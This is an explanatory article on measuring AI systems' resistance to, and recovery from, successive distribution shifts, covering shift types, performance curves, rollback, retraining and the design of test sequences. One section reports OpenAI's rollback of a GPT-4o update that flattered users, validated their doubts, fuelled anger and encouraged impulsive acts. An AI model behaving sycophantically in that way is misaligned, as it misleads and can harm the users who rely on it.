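# Measuring how AI systems withstand and recover from successive distribution shifts

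## Distribution shifts in sequence and the curve that records their effect

A machine learning model takes an input x, such as a photograph, a loan application or a list of symptoms, and returns an output y, such as a label, a risk or a diagnosis. Before release, developers fit the model to examples and test it on further examples of the same kind. The test score predicts performance in use only while the new data resemble those examples, which they seldom do for long. Cameras age, customers come and go, and spammers rewrite their messages once a filter catches them. A *distribution shift* is a change, relative to the training data, in the data a system receives or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs.

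Many AI systems stay in service long enough to undergo several distribution shifts. Each shift may lower performance, and the system or its maintainers may recover some of what was lost before the next shift. The tools for measuring these changes in performance come from two bodies of work. Machine learning researchers have classified the ways data change. Engineers and ecologists, who have studied disturbances to power grids and forests for decades, supply the curve that shows loss and recovery.

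### What changes when a distribution shifts

The *joint distribution* P(x, y) gives the probability that a system meets the input x together with the correct output y. It splits into two factors, in either of two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x) = P(x | y) · P(y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which studies models that estimate what students know, sorts distribution shifts by which factor changes. In the notation for these factors, P(x) is the frequency of each kind of input, and P(y) is the frequency of each correct output. P(y | x) is the probability of an output given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input given the output.

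In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then applied to cartoons. The labels still apply in the same way, but the training data contained no cartoons. In *label shift*, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms don't change. In *concept drift*, P(y | x) changes while P(x) stays the same. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a change in tax law, after which a taxpayer who was compliant last year may no longer be, even though their affairs are the same.

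Concept drift is difficult to handle because it changes P(y | x), which a classifier tries to estimate, and can leave P(x) unchanged. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" while the pictures stay the same. Nobody could detect the swap from the pictures alone. Because correct labels often reach a deployed system late, *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) treats a change in P(x) as an early warning, but this method cannot detect concept drift when P(x) stays the same.

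Real changes rarely fit into just one category. In an example from Webb and colleagues, a factory makes products a and b in equal numbers, each with a defect rate of 0.1. The factory then halves product a's defect rate to 0.05. The mix of products, P(x), is unchanged, so this is concept drift. But the overall defect rate falls from 0.1 to 0.075, and product a's share of the defective items falls from a half to a third, so P(y) and P(x | y) change too. Some mixed cases have their own names. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists sub-population shift, in which the data come from the same groups as before but in different proportions.

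Authors use these terms differently. Webb and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in P(x, y) and call a change in P(y | x) "class drift". From here on, "distribution shift" means any change in P(x, y), and "concept drift" means only a change in P(y | x).

### Why a sequence is more than several single tests

A *shift sequence* is a series of distribution shifts applied one after another to the same running system, without resetting it in between. An engineer testing a classifier on three shifts, A, B and C, could apply them as a shift sequence or expose a separate identical copy to each one. Both procedures give the same scores for a model that never changes and keeps no memory of past inputs, because its score under B does not depend on what came before. The scores can differ considerably for a system that learns in use, because it enters B with parameters that A has altered, and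 C with parameters that both have altered. What it learned from A may help with B if the two are alike, or may have overwritten something it needs for B. Separate tests cannot detect either effect, whereas the results of a shift sequence can depend on the order of the shifts.

Shifts also differ in how quickly they happen. Webb and colleagues call a drift abrupt if the passage from one stable distribution to the next takes no longer than a limit the analyst sets to suit the domain. A market crash is abrupt, while a recession moves prices slowly into a new pattern. An analyst can count losses and recovery from the date of an abrupt shift, but a gradual shift has no such date, and a system may already be adapting while the data are still changing, so that loss and recovery overlap in the record. Performance may also fall suddenly even when the data change slowly. Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues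 (2023) point out in *A resilience glossary shaped by context*, their survey of terms for power, water and transport networks, that a disturbance that builds up slowly can still end in sudden collapse once it passes a tipping point.

Old conditions can also come back. Seasons recur, and people switch between using a phone app one way at home and another way at work. Webb and colleagues call very brief changes blips, such as a one-day sale at an online shop. A model that adjusts to the sale may do worse when ordinary trade resumes, unless someone restores an earlier saved version of the system, which is called a *rollback*. A reset is a rollback to the version first deployed.

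Webb and colleagues define two quantities that show why a return to old conditions deserves its own test. The *magnitude* of a drift is the distance between the starting and ending distributions, and its *path length* is the total distance travelled between them. Data that go from winter to summer and back to the same winter have a magnitude of zero and a positive path length. Anyone who compared only the first and last batches would conclude that nothing had shifted, although a system that had adapted throughout might not have returned to its original state.

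### Fixed, retrained and adapting models

How much of this applies depends on whether and how the model changes after release. A *fixed model* does not change. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a cat detector built into a pet door, sold to a customer and never updated. A *model retrained at intervals* is fixed between updates. Its developers collect recent data with correct labels, retrain the model and replace the old version, either on a schedule or when a monitoring program reports a shift, though they have to wait if the labels arrive late.

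The third arrangement is a *model that adapts during use*, which updates as inputs arrive. In online learning, the model receives the correct answer after each prediction, as when it forecasts tomorrow's share price. In *test-time adaptation*, the model updates from unlabelled inputs alone, so an update can make its predictions worse without anything in the data to correct it.

Models that adapt after deployment are harder to assess, and many evaluations leave them out. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) analysed over 500 models but included only systems trained once and then deployed. They argue that a system that adapts needs either a new assessment every time it changes or a guarantee about the adaptation process itself. Testing on a sequence of shifts falls between these two options because it assesses the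 adaptation process over several changes, but only those included in the test.

*RESMETRIC* (2025), a work on computing resilience measures, includes a small comparison of models' classification accuracy over successive batches of data. The accuracy of a model trained offline worsened, while the other models stayed above a threshold of 80% until near the end. But the offline model was below the threshold from the beginning, so some of its deficit cannot come from the shifts, and the result is weaker evidence for updating models than it looks.

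### The performance curve

A *performance curve* plots a measure of performance, such as accuracy, over time or over the number of inputs seen. In *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), where the system learns online, the horizontal axis shows iterations. The idealised curve starts in a steady state. A disturbance then causes performance to drop to a lowest point, where it may stay for a time. Performance then rises and levels off in a new steady state. Authors name these phases differently, but Mentges and colleagues found that they agree on the order.

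Engineers often simplify the dip to a triangle, or to a trapezoid, which allows for a flat stretch at the bottom. Both shapes require someone to decide where one phase ends and the next begins. In *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026) warn that every summary of the curve depends on that decision. Two analysts who draw the boundaries by hand can get different results from the same data. Strzoda and colleagues trained classifiers to mark the phases automatically, using data from simulated wireless networks in which one, two or three of the four transmitters failed after 40 seconds and came back 20 or 40 seconds later.

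In those simulations performance returned to its old level, so they merged the last phase with the first. That step does not apply to most distribution shifts, because the data often stay changed, whereas a transmitter comes back on. Ecologists distinguish a *pulse* disturbance, which is over almost at once, from a *press* disturbance, whose effect lasts. Under a press disturbance, the new steady state may be permanently below the old one. It is also less clear what a return to normal would mean for software, which has no broken part to repair. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (2025) makes a related distinction between elastic systems, which spring back repeatedly, and plastic ones, which settle into a new configuration and have to maintain their performance there. A model that adapts to a lasting shift is closer to the plastic kind.

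A single curve with one dip is also weak evidence. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) observes that such a curve records one system's response to one event, and that several curves provide more information about the general ability behind them. A sequence of shifts produces several dips on one curve, but these dips are not independent repetitions because the system has changed between the first shift and the third.

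### Resistance, failure, recovery and resilience

Researchers use the terms for what the curve shows inconsistently. Mentges and colleagues cite a review that compared 251 definitions of resilience. Two of the oldest conflict. The ecologist C. S. Holling defined resilience as the capacity to absorb change while keeping the same internal relationships, whereas Stuart Pimm defined it as the speed of return to equilibrium. In microbial ecology, *Integrating Ecological and Engineering Concepts of Resilience in Microbial Communities* distinguishes resistance (keeping a function going) from resilience (getting it back) and notes that other authors use "resilience" to mean robustness.

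Papers on AI also define robustness in different ways. Corso and colleagues define distribution-shift robustness as the ability to generalise to data from a different distribution, without mentioning recovery. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) study software that helps operators relieve overloaded power lines. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, they define robustness as maintaining performance under perturbation and resilience as adapting and recovering. They add that the European Union's AI Act requires robustness but gives no method for quantifying it. *RESMETRIC* measures robustness at the lowest point of each dip in performance. An adapting system may reach that point only after it has begun to respond, so the measurement may also reflect a poor response.

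*Geographic and thematic gaps in wildfire resilience research* found that only 21.9% of the papers it reviewed defined resilience. Those definitions broadly agreed on two components, resistance and recovery. The definitions below follow that division.

| Term | Meaning | On the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance | How much performance a system keeps when a shift arrives, before it changes in response; often called robustness | The height of the curve just after the shift |
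| Requirement | The lowest performance the user accepts, fixed before the test | A horizontal line |
| Failure | Performance below the requirement | Any stretch under that line |
| Recovery | Return to a stated level of performance after a loss, held for a stated time and by stated means | The climb and the level stretch that confirms it |
| Resilience | Resistance and recovery taken together | The whole dip |

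Whether a loss of performance leads to failure depends on how far above the requirement the system started, so a system just above it can fail after a slight loss. A fixed model may resist a shift well but has no means of its own to regain what it does lose. The "stated means" belong in the definition because a model that adapts unaided and one that an engineer rolls back can trace the same curve while using very different resources. Mentges and colleagues recall that ecologists ask of any claim about resilience what is resilient and to what. A system may be resilient in accuracy but not in speed, or to new cameras but not to new customers.

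### An example series and an example matrix

The data in the two tables below are invented so that different measures can be applied to the same numbers. The *example series* gives the weekly accuracy of a classifier that adapts during use, over 18 weeks and three shifts. The required accuracy is 80%.

| Weeks | Data | Adapting system, week by week (%) | Frozen copy (%) | Freshly trained reference (%) |
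|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 90 | 90 | – |
| 2–6 | Shift A | 70, 80, 90, 90, 90 | 70 | 90 |
| 7–12 | Shift B | 66, 72, 78, 84, 88, 88 | 62 | 90 |
| 13–18 | Shift C | 60, 64, 68, 72, 76, 76 | 55 | 76 |

The last two columns are for comparison. The *frozen copy* is the system as first deployed, run on the same sequence and never updated. If the adapting system performed worse than the frozen copy at any point, adapting would have done harm. This is called *collapse*, and it does not occur here. The *freshly trained reference* is a model trained on data from the new distribution, and its performance estimates what is attainable there.

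In the row for shift B, the system starts from a steady state of 90%. Its accuracy drops to 66% in week 7, which is also its lowest point, then climbs and levels off at 88% in weeks 11 and 12. The frozen copy stays at 62% throughout. Weeks 7 to 9 count as failure because the system's accuracy is below 80%. Under shift C, even the freshly trained reference reaches only 76%, so a system can match the reference and still count as failing.

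At each point, the series shows performance only on the current data. To measure how well the system still handles earlier conditions, a tester can save a copy of it at deployment and another at the end of each shift, then score every copy on separate test sets from all four distributions. The *example matrix* shows the results, again as accuracy in per cent.

| Copy saved | Original data | A | B | C |
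|---|---|---|---|---|
| At deployment | 90 | 70 | 62 | 55 |
| After A | 84 | 90 | 66 | 56 |
| After B | 78 | 82 | 88 | 60 |
| After C | 70 | 75 | 80 | 76 |

Each row shows one saved copy's accuracy on all the data. The copy saved after B scores 78% on the original data, 82% on A, 88% on B, which it has just learned, and 60% on C, which it has not yet encountered. That 60% is also the first value under C in the series, because this copy is the one in use when week 13 begins. Each column shows how accuracy on one kind of data changes over the life of the system. Accuracy on A starts at 70%, reaches 90% once the system has learned from A, and falls to 82% and then 75% as it learns from B and C. *Forgetting* is this loss of accuracy on an earlier distribution after learning from a later one. *Plasticity* is the ability to go on learning from new data, and it affects the entries for data just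 learned, which are 90% on A, 88% on B and 76% on C.

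## Deciding what counts as recovery when nothing can be repaired

When a mechanic replaces a worn bearing in a pump, the pump matches its specification again, it moves as much water as before, and the households on the line have water. The repair restores the pump's state, its performance and the service it provides all at once, because only the pump had changed.

A distribution shift does not change a fixed model's weights (the numbers set during training), so there is no damage to repair. In the example series, the frozen copy's performance falls from 90% to 55%, and restoring its saved state would not help because that state has not changed. Its performance can return only if the data change back or the model changes. The service can return without either if somebody else does the work. Anyone who reports that an AI system has recovered therefore has to say whether a saved state, the performance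 or the service was restored.

### Whether a shift is a fault

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard vocabulary that engineers of reliable computers use for breakdowns. A *service failure* occurs when the service a system delivers deviates from what it is meant to do. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in a bank's computer, the ray is the fault and the wrong bit is the error. A failure follows only if a program reads the bit and prints a wrong balance.

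The idea of failure needs one adjustment to apply to shifts, because every wrong answer is a service failure, and a classifier with 90% accuracy gives a wrong answer to one input in ten even in a good week. Avizienis and colleagues use the term "dependability failure" for service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. In the example series, "failure" means a dependability failure, which occurs when accuracy falls below the required 80%.

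Errors are harder to classify. After a change in tax law, the weights that encode last year's rule produce wrong answers, so they fit the definition of an error. Yet the same weights were right on the last day of the old law, and nothing in the computer changed overnight. The new law made them wrong by changing what the system is meant to do, not by corrupting its state as the cosmic ray did.

The shift itself is one candidate for the fault. Avizienis and colleagues hold that an external fault can harm a system only if the system already has an internal vulnerability, as when radiation harms a chip that lacks shielding. A cat-and-dog classifier that fails on cartoons might have such a vulnerability if it relies on the texture of fur, which photographs show and cartoons leave out. A better model could have avoided relying on texture. But no model trained on last year's tax returns could have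 followed a law that nobody had written yet, so calling its ignorance a vulnerability seems strained.

The fault may also lie in the specification. If a developer promises a classifier for "pictures" after thinking only of photographs, the description of the environment of use contains what Avizienis and colleagues call an omission fault. They define failure by the system's function rather than its written description, so a system can meet its specification in full and still fail. They accept that people may dispute some of these failures and may recognise them only by their consequences.

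Laprie's later work avoids this difficulty. Dacier, a computer security researcher, quotes his definition of resilience as "the persistence of service delivery that can justifiably be trusted, when facing changes". A new tax law is a change, whether or not it is a fault. The older vocabulary of faults is still useful for choosing a remedy. An engineer who blames a recent update will want to undo it, while one who blames the specification may restrict what the system is used for. When only the world has changed, the options are to wait or to have the system learn the new conditions.

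### The routes back

Sometimes a shift passes and a fixed model regains its old performance exactly, so the only harm is the mistakes it made in the meantime. An adapting model may not recover this way. For example, if the conditions of week 1 came back, the copy saved after shift C would start at 70%, which is below the requirement. Waiting doesn't help if the shift lasts, and people may not know on the first day whether it will.

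Rollback restores a saved version of the system and discards everything the system has learned since the save, good or bad. Performance recovers only if the saved version does well on current data.

A system that adapts during use regains performance on the current data without returning to its old state. Under shift B, adaptation raises the example system from 66% to 88%. It also takes computing time, may cause forgetting, and creates the risk that one bad update leads to more. Test-time adaptation cannot work if the unlabelled inputs show no sign of the change, as with the swapped cat and dog labels, though a system that receives the correct answers can still learn the swap.

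Retraining also restores performance, but developers have to wait for labels and then check the result. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, notes that new weights require validation before release. If the data shift again during this delay, the new version will already be out of date. Retraining may also leave performance below the required level, as it does for the freshly trained reference under shift C. Developers who still need 80% will probably have to find more informative inputs or a better kind of model.

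Handing cases to a person or a fallback system restores the service but leaves the model unchanged. Suppose that in week 13, when the example system scores 60%, people who are right 95% of the time take over six in every ten cases, chosen at random. The service is then right in 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 60 = 81% of cases, which meets the requirement. This takes staff time, and the service's accuracy no longer shows how well the model is performing. Avizienis and colleagues call this kind of systematic compensation masking, and warn that it can conceal a growing loss of spare capacity. If the model got worse and the staff took on more cases, the service's accuracy might stay at 81% until the staff could take no more.

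A fallback system also has to differ from the model it replaces. For software flaws that recur under the same conditions, Avizienis and colleagues call for separate designs that perform the same function, since identical copies would share the flaw. By the same reasoning, two classifiers trained on the same photographs are likely to fail on the same cartoons. People are a more independent fallback, but a new disease may be as unfamiliar to the doctor as to the diagnostic model. Handing over only some cases also fails if nobody can tell which ones need a second opinion.

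The remaining option is to narrow the permitted use, which restores acceptable performance on fewer inputs. Suppose week 13 brought inputs from B and C in equal numbers. The copy saved after B scores 88% on B and 60% on C, or 74% overall. If the operator refused all inputs from C, accuracy on the rest would be 88%, but half the users would get no answer. The operator must be able to tell the two kinds of input apart on arrival. Narrowing doesn't help when every input has changed, and its most extreme form is shutting the system down.

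### Why rollback cures a bad update but not a changed world

Let a(v, D) be the accuracy of version v of a system on data D. A bad update changes v, and a distribution shift changes D. Either can lower a(v, D), and the performance curve may look the same in both cases. Rollback replaces v and leaves D alone. Going back from the current version v₂ to an earlier version v₁ changes accuracy by

a(v₁, D) − a(v₂, D)

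This is positive only if the earlier version does better on the data arriving now.

At the end of week 18, an engineer could roll the example system back to the version first deployed. This would raise accuracy from 70% to 90% if the original data return, but lower it from 76% to 55% if shift C persists. If a share p of the inputs is like the original data and the rest are from C, accuracy changes by 20p − 21(1 − p) points, so rollback helps when p is above about 51%. The deployed version's accuracy on this mixture is 90p + 55(1 − p), which meets the 80% requirement only when p is at least about 71%. When p is between these two thresholds, rollback improves accuracy but the system still fails the requirement.

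Restoring a more recent copy does not solve the problem. The copy saved after B would score 88% if B returned, but it scores 60% on C. No saved copy beats the current version on C, because none had learned from C.

If engineers have labels for some recent inputs, they can use the same comparison to find the cause of a loss by running the previous and new versions on those inputs. If the previous version does better, the update is at least partly to blame. If both have dropped by similar amounts, the data have probably changed. Avizienis and colleagues describe a related test for computer errors, which rules out an intermittent fault if the error recurs after it has been handled. Engineers may then follow a failed rollback with *rollforward*, which is closer to retraining because it takes the system to a new state instead of an old one.

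OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company withdrew a bad update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday the company had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

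In the notation above, v had changed, but D had had little time to change. OpenAI traced the behaviour to several training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The previous version had not been trained with these changes, so restoring it removed the cause from the running service.

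The evidence that the rollback worked comes from OpenAI itself. Its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the restored version as having "more balanced behavior", but neither of its posts on the episode reports measurements of sycophancy before and after the rollback. At the time, the company's release process had no test for sycophancy. The rollback also did not fix the process that had produced the update, and OpenAI announced further work on its training methods and evaluations. Engineers in computing usually follow this order, restoring the service first and correcting the underlying flaw later.

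The rollback also could not reverse a slower change in how people used ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun to use it for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much even a year earlier. This shift in inputs made flattery more dangerous and remained after the earlier model was restored. OpenAI responded by making this use a larger part of its safety work. The rollback could not retract advice already given either, a limitation that matters more for AI agents whose actions someone would have to undo.

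### Returning to the old state or settling into a new one

Ecologists have long disagreed about whether resilience means returning to an earlier state. According to Psych Safety's summary of *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) called a system stable if it returned quickly to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and used "resilience" only for persistence. In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, Holling (1996) used the word for both properties. *Engineering resilience* is resistance to disturbance near an equilibrium and speed of return to it. *Ecological resilience* is the size of the disturbance that a system can absorb before its structure changes and it moves to a different stable state.

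Holling pictures the system as a ball in a landscape. Engineering resilience depends on how hard it is to move the ball from the bottom of its valley and how fast it rolls back. Ecological resilience depends on how far the ball can move before it crosses a ridge into the next valley. In a steep, narrow valley, the ball rolls back quickly but doesn't have to move far to cross the ridge. The two kinds of resilience are related, however. *Return times and resilience* points out that a system that recovers rapidly from small disturbances may take a long time to recover from one that carries it close to the ridge, and will not return at all once it crosses.

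Ecological and engineering resilience can also move in opposite directions. In Holling's example, wild herds in east and south Africa grazed dry grasslands in intense bursts, which preserved a balance between drought-resistant grasses and more productive ones. Ranchers replaced the bursts with steady, moderate grazing by cattle. The productive grasses took over and the land yielded more for a while, but a drought it could once have withstood could now turn it into shrubland. Its ecological resilience had fallen, though its engineering resilience might still have been high.

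Neither definition quite fits a model that settles into a new configuration. If recovery means a return to 90% accuracy, the example system never recovers from shift B, because it levels off at 88%, even though it meets the requirement from week 10. If recovery means a return to the old weights, the system doesn't recover from shift A either, even though its accuracy returns to 90%. The ecological definition treats a move to a different state as the limit of resilience, but an adapting model has to change its state to cope with a lasting shift.

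The ecological idea works better if the system's function must persist but its weights may change. Holling partly supports this by describing ecological resilience as maintaining the existence of a function and engineering resilience as maintaining its efficiency. Limn, a publication that devoted an issue to systemic risk, describes his 1973 article as drawing attention to systems that survive disturbances "if often in different forms". A classifier's ecological resilience would then be the largest shift after which it can still perform acceptably, however much its weights have changed. Speed still matters, but the tester measures how quickly performance reaches a level that is reasonable for the new data.

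An adapting model can also end up in a state where it no longer performs its function. A classifier that learns from its own predictions may drift towards giving every input the same label, after which each update reinforces that tendency. Holling describes ecosystems that leave such a state only if managers intervene, and sometimes not even then. For a model, the intervention is a reset, and some experimenters schedule periodic resets to keep the model from reaching that state.

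Holling's evidence comes from ecosystems, so it does not show that models which adapt closely to current data become fragile in the same way, but it is a reason to check whether they do. Between deployment and week 18, the example system gains 21 points on C and loses 20 on the original data, and the performance curve shows only the gain.

### Whether help from engineers counts

OpenAI's staff noticed the problem with GPT-4o, chose the remedy and rolled the model back, with no contribution from the model itself. Some researchers would not call this resilience in the model. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* counts design done in advance as robustness and uses "resilience" only for adaptation while the network is running. By that standard, a model that engineers have to retrain is not resilient, however quickly they do it.

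A model's score should exclude engineers' work. Otherwise, a poor model with a large maintenance team could beat a better one with no team, and the comparison would be between the teams. Help may also be unavailable, as in Avizienis and colleagues' example of a deep space probe, whose hardware nobody can reach to repair.

The same paper also gives an argument for the other side. It says that maintenance involves an external agent and fault tolerance does not, but adds that repair is itself a form of fault tolerance in a larger system that includes the machine and the people who mend it. Laprie's definition of resilience, which concerns the persistence of a trusted service, is easy to apply to that larger system. For example, patients need a correct diagnosis and have little reason to care whether the model or a radiologist supplied it.

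The boundary is also hard to draw in practice. A script that restores yesterday's version whenever accuracy drops does the same thing as an engineer who types the command, and an engineer wrote the script. A model that updates itself through online learning may still depend on people for the correct answers. If clinicians label a thousand scans for it, they have helped it recover, just as they would have by retraining it.

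Gao and colleagues avoid having to choose by treating autonomy, or how much a robot depends on human assistance to work, recover and keep operating, separately from robustness, efficiency and safety. They also caution that withholding assistance a robot needs can undermine safety or stop it from finishing the task. A tester who scored every request for help as a failure would favour robots that carry on when they should stop.

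It seems better to report unaided recovery and recovery with human help separately, because the two sides mostly want answers to different questions. A buyer comparing models needs to know how much each can recover unaided, while a hospital manager needs to know whether the service will return and how many staff it will take. Under shift C, the example system reaches 76% on its own and fails. If people who are right 95% of the time handled a random 60% of cases, the service would reach about 87%. A tester who logs every intervention can report both figures.

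### A definition to fix before the test

Testers who choose a definition of recovery after seeing the results can usually find one that the system meets. The table applies three possible recovery levels to the example series, each of which the system has to hold for two consecutive weeks.

| Level to regain | Shift A | Shift B | Shift C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy, 90% | Yes | No | No |
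| Requirement, 80% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Within 2 points of the freshly trained reference | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The same 18 weeks contain one, two or three recoveries, depending on which row of the table defines recovery. The requirement suits a tester who wants to know whether the system is fit for use. The reference is better for judging how well the system learns, because it accounts for data becoming harder. The original accuracy makes sense mainly when the old conditions are expected to return.

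A requirement can also be too strict. Avizienis and colleagues cite a project to replace the ageing US air traffic control systems, whose requirements at first allowed only three seconds of complete outage a year. A new contract in 1994 allowed five minutes, a hundred times as long. A tester who fixes a level in advance can still correct it in this way, but should record the change and report the results under both levels.

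Before setting the level that counts as recovery, the tester has to choose what to measure. OpenAI gave the sycophantic GPT-4o update to a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it, so a curve of user approval might have shown an improvement. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a robot may complete every motion of washing a cup, but the tester needs a separate test to check whether the cup is clean.

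The holding time makes it less likely that sampling error will be mistaken for recovery. If the tester estimates accuracy each week from 100 labelled inputs and the true accuracy is 78%, the standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 100), or about 4 points. The system will then appear to reach 80% in roughly one week out of three. If the samples are independent, it will do so in both of two given weeks only about one time in eight. A longer hold reduces the risk further but requires a longer test. With a hold of three weeks, the bottom row of the table would no longer show recovery from B or C, because the system comes within 2 points of the reference only in the last two weeks of each shift. The tester could not tell whether it would have stayed there.

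The definition should also list the help allowed: labels, rollbacks, retraining and cases that people take over, with a limit on each.

Finally, the tester should state what must not get worse while the system recovers. Software engineers do something similar when they check that fixing a flaw has had no undesired consequences, which Avizienis and colleagues call nonregression verification. For an adapting model, this check should include accuracy on earlier data, to catch forgetting. It may also include results for particular groups of users, or behaviour such as sycophancy that the main score leaves out.

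For the example system, a complete definition of recovery could require at least 80% accuracy on current data for two consecutive weeks, achieved with unlabelled inputs and no help from engineers. It would also require accuracy on the original data to still be at least 80% when the shift ends. By this definition, the system recovers only from shift A. It also regains 80% on current data under shift B, but the copy saved after B scores 78% on the original data.

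## Building the test sequence and choosing systems to compare with

After defining recovery, the tester has to choose the shifts, put them in order and choose which other systems to test on them. Most of the evidence on how these choices affect results comes from image classifiers that use test-time adaptation. Researchers usually take the shifts from ImageNet-C, a dataset Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released in 2019. It consists of 75 copies of the 50,000 validation photographs in ImageNet, a collection of labelled images in 1,000 classes. Each copy has one of 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, snow or JPEG compression, at one of five severities.

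### Kind and severity

A corruption changes a photograph but not its correct label, so ImageNet-C tests covariate shift. Testers can add a form of label shift by grouping photographs of the same class together, so that the mix of classes changes over time. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) did this with 14 systems in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, and no system's average accuracy changed by more than 0.7 points. Concept drift is harder to add, because a system that learns from unlabelled inputs cannot detect swapped labels, and the test would measure only the loss of accuracy.

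Researchers often use only the highest severity, as in *Learn Faster and Remember More* (2025). A severe shift leaves more accuracy to recover, which makes differences between methods easier to see, but those differences may not hold for milder shifts. Lim and colleagues compared ROID with and without periodic resets on three streams of images. ROID keeps blending the adapted weights with the original ones. Resets raised its accuracy only on the hardest stream, from 12.5% to 15.4%, where the frozen copy scored 1.3%. They lowered it slightly on the other two, from 40.5% to 40.1% where the frozen copy scored 17%, and from 49.9% to 49.7% where the frozen copy scored 34%.

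### Speed, order and length

Joining the 15 corruptions end to end makes the data change abruptly from one to the next, so recovery is easy to time. But Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, point out that real changes, such as nightfall or dust collecting on a camera, are often smooth, and a system that detects sudden changes may miss slow ones. *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) includes a separate test in which the severity varies gradually.

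The order of the shifts matters because a system may carry something over from one to the next. *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (2025) uses a common fixed order that starts with three kinds of noise, continues with four kinds of blur and ends with JPEG compression. This order places similar corruptions next to each other, so what a system learns from one may help with the next more than it would in a random order. Fifteen corruptions can be arranged in about 1.3 trillion orders, so a single order is a small sample. *NEO* (2025) uses a new random order for each repetition. *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* averages over ten random orders and cautions that the choice of orders may still affect how methods compare.

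A tester with only three shifts can run the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, which put each shift in each position once. In the example matrix, the system starts shift C with 60% accuracy, compared with 55% for the version first deployed. Running B-C-A can show whether learning from B alone gives the same gain, which A-B-C cannot show because C follows both A and B.

Slow damage appears only if the test sequence is long enough. *Learn Faster and Remember More* uses 5,000 images for each corruption in ImageNet-C, or 75,000 in total. A system that updates after every 64 images makes about 1,200 updates on these. Using all 50,000 images for each corruption gives 750,000 images and about 11,700 updates. The longest streams that Press and colleagues built have 7.5 million images, enough for about 117,000 updates.

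### Returning conditions and advance warning

A test can show whether a system keeps anything useful from earlier shifts only if some conditions return. Lim and colleagues repeated a fixed cycle of four corruptions 20 times. ROID's accuracy rose from 35.3% on the first cycle to 38.0% on the last. With periodic resets, it rose only from 35.6% to 35.8%, so the resets removed nearly all the benefit of having seen the corruptions before. In *SloMo-Fast*, Iftee, Hossain and colleagues (2025) built the Cyclic-TTA benchmark to test systems on recurring conditions. They distinguish how much performance a system loses on earlier conditions from how quickly it recovers when those conditions return.

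The tester also has to decide whether to tell the system when a shift occurs. In *Learn Faster and Remember More*, as in most work on test-time adaptation, the system isn't told. If the tester runs the test both ways, the difference between the two results estimates how much performance the system loses by failing to detect the shift. Any remaining loss comes from failing to adapt to it.

A regular schedule can also favour a system that resets at fixed intervals, because the resets may happen to fall at good moments. Lim and colleagues checked this by randomly varying how long each corruption lasted. On the hardest level, periodic resets raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6% to 14.0% under the regular schedule but lowered it from 16.5% to 16.0% under the random one. The comparison used only one order of corruptions. ROID without resets also did much better under the random schedule, which suggests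 that the two streams differed in more than regularity.

### Synthetic sequences and naturally dated data

A tester can replay dated historical data in chronological order instead of creating shifts. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) provides five datasets for this: American school yearbook portraits from 1930 to 2013, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and the titles of research preprints. The tasks include predicting land use, readmission to hospital within 15 days and the category of a preprint. Some of the changes go beyond covariate shift. For instance, "neural network attack" was once typical of computer security papers but later became more common in machine learning, so the same title could need a different label.

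Yao and colleagues tested models in two ways. In Eval-Fix, the simpler one, developers train a model on data up to a chosen date (1970 for the yearbook portraits) and test it on everything later. The two scores are the average accuracy over the later periods and the accuracy in the worst one. In Eval-Stream, developers update the model at each period and test it on the next K periods, where the tester chooses K. With K = 1, the scores taken from the example matrix would be 70% (the deployed version on A), 66% (the copy saved after A on B) and 60% (the copy saved after B on C), which average 65.3%. In each case the model has not yet learned from the data it is tested on, so this average does not measure recovery.

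Under both procedures, performance fell by an average of 20% between the training period and later data, and none of the 13 methods that Yao and colleagues tried closed the gap. They included only datasets on which performance dropped substantially and gradually, and left out those with sudden shifts, so the 20% is not an estimate of how much performance usually falls over time.

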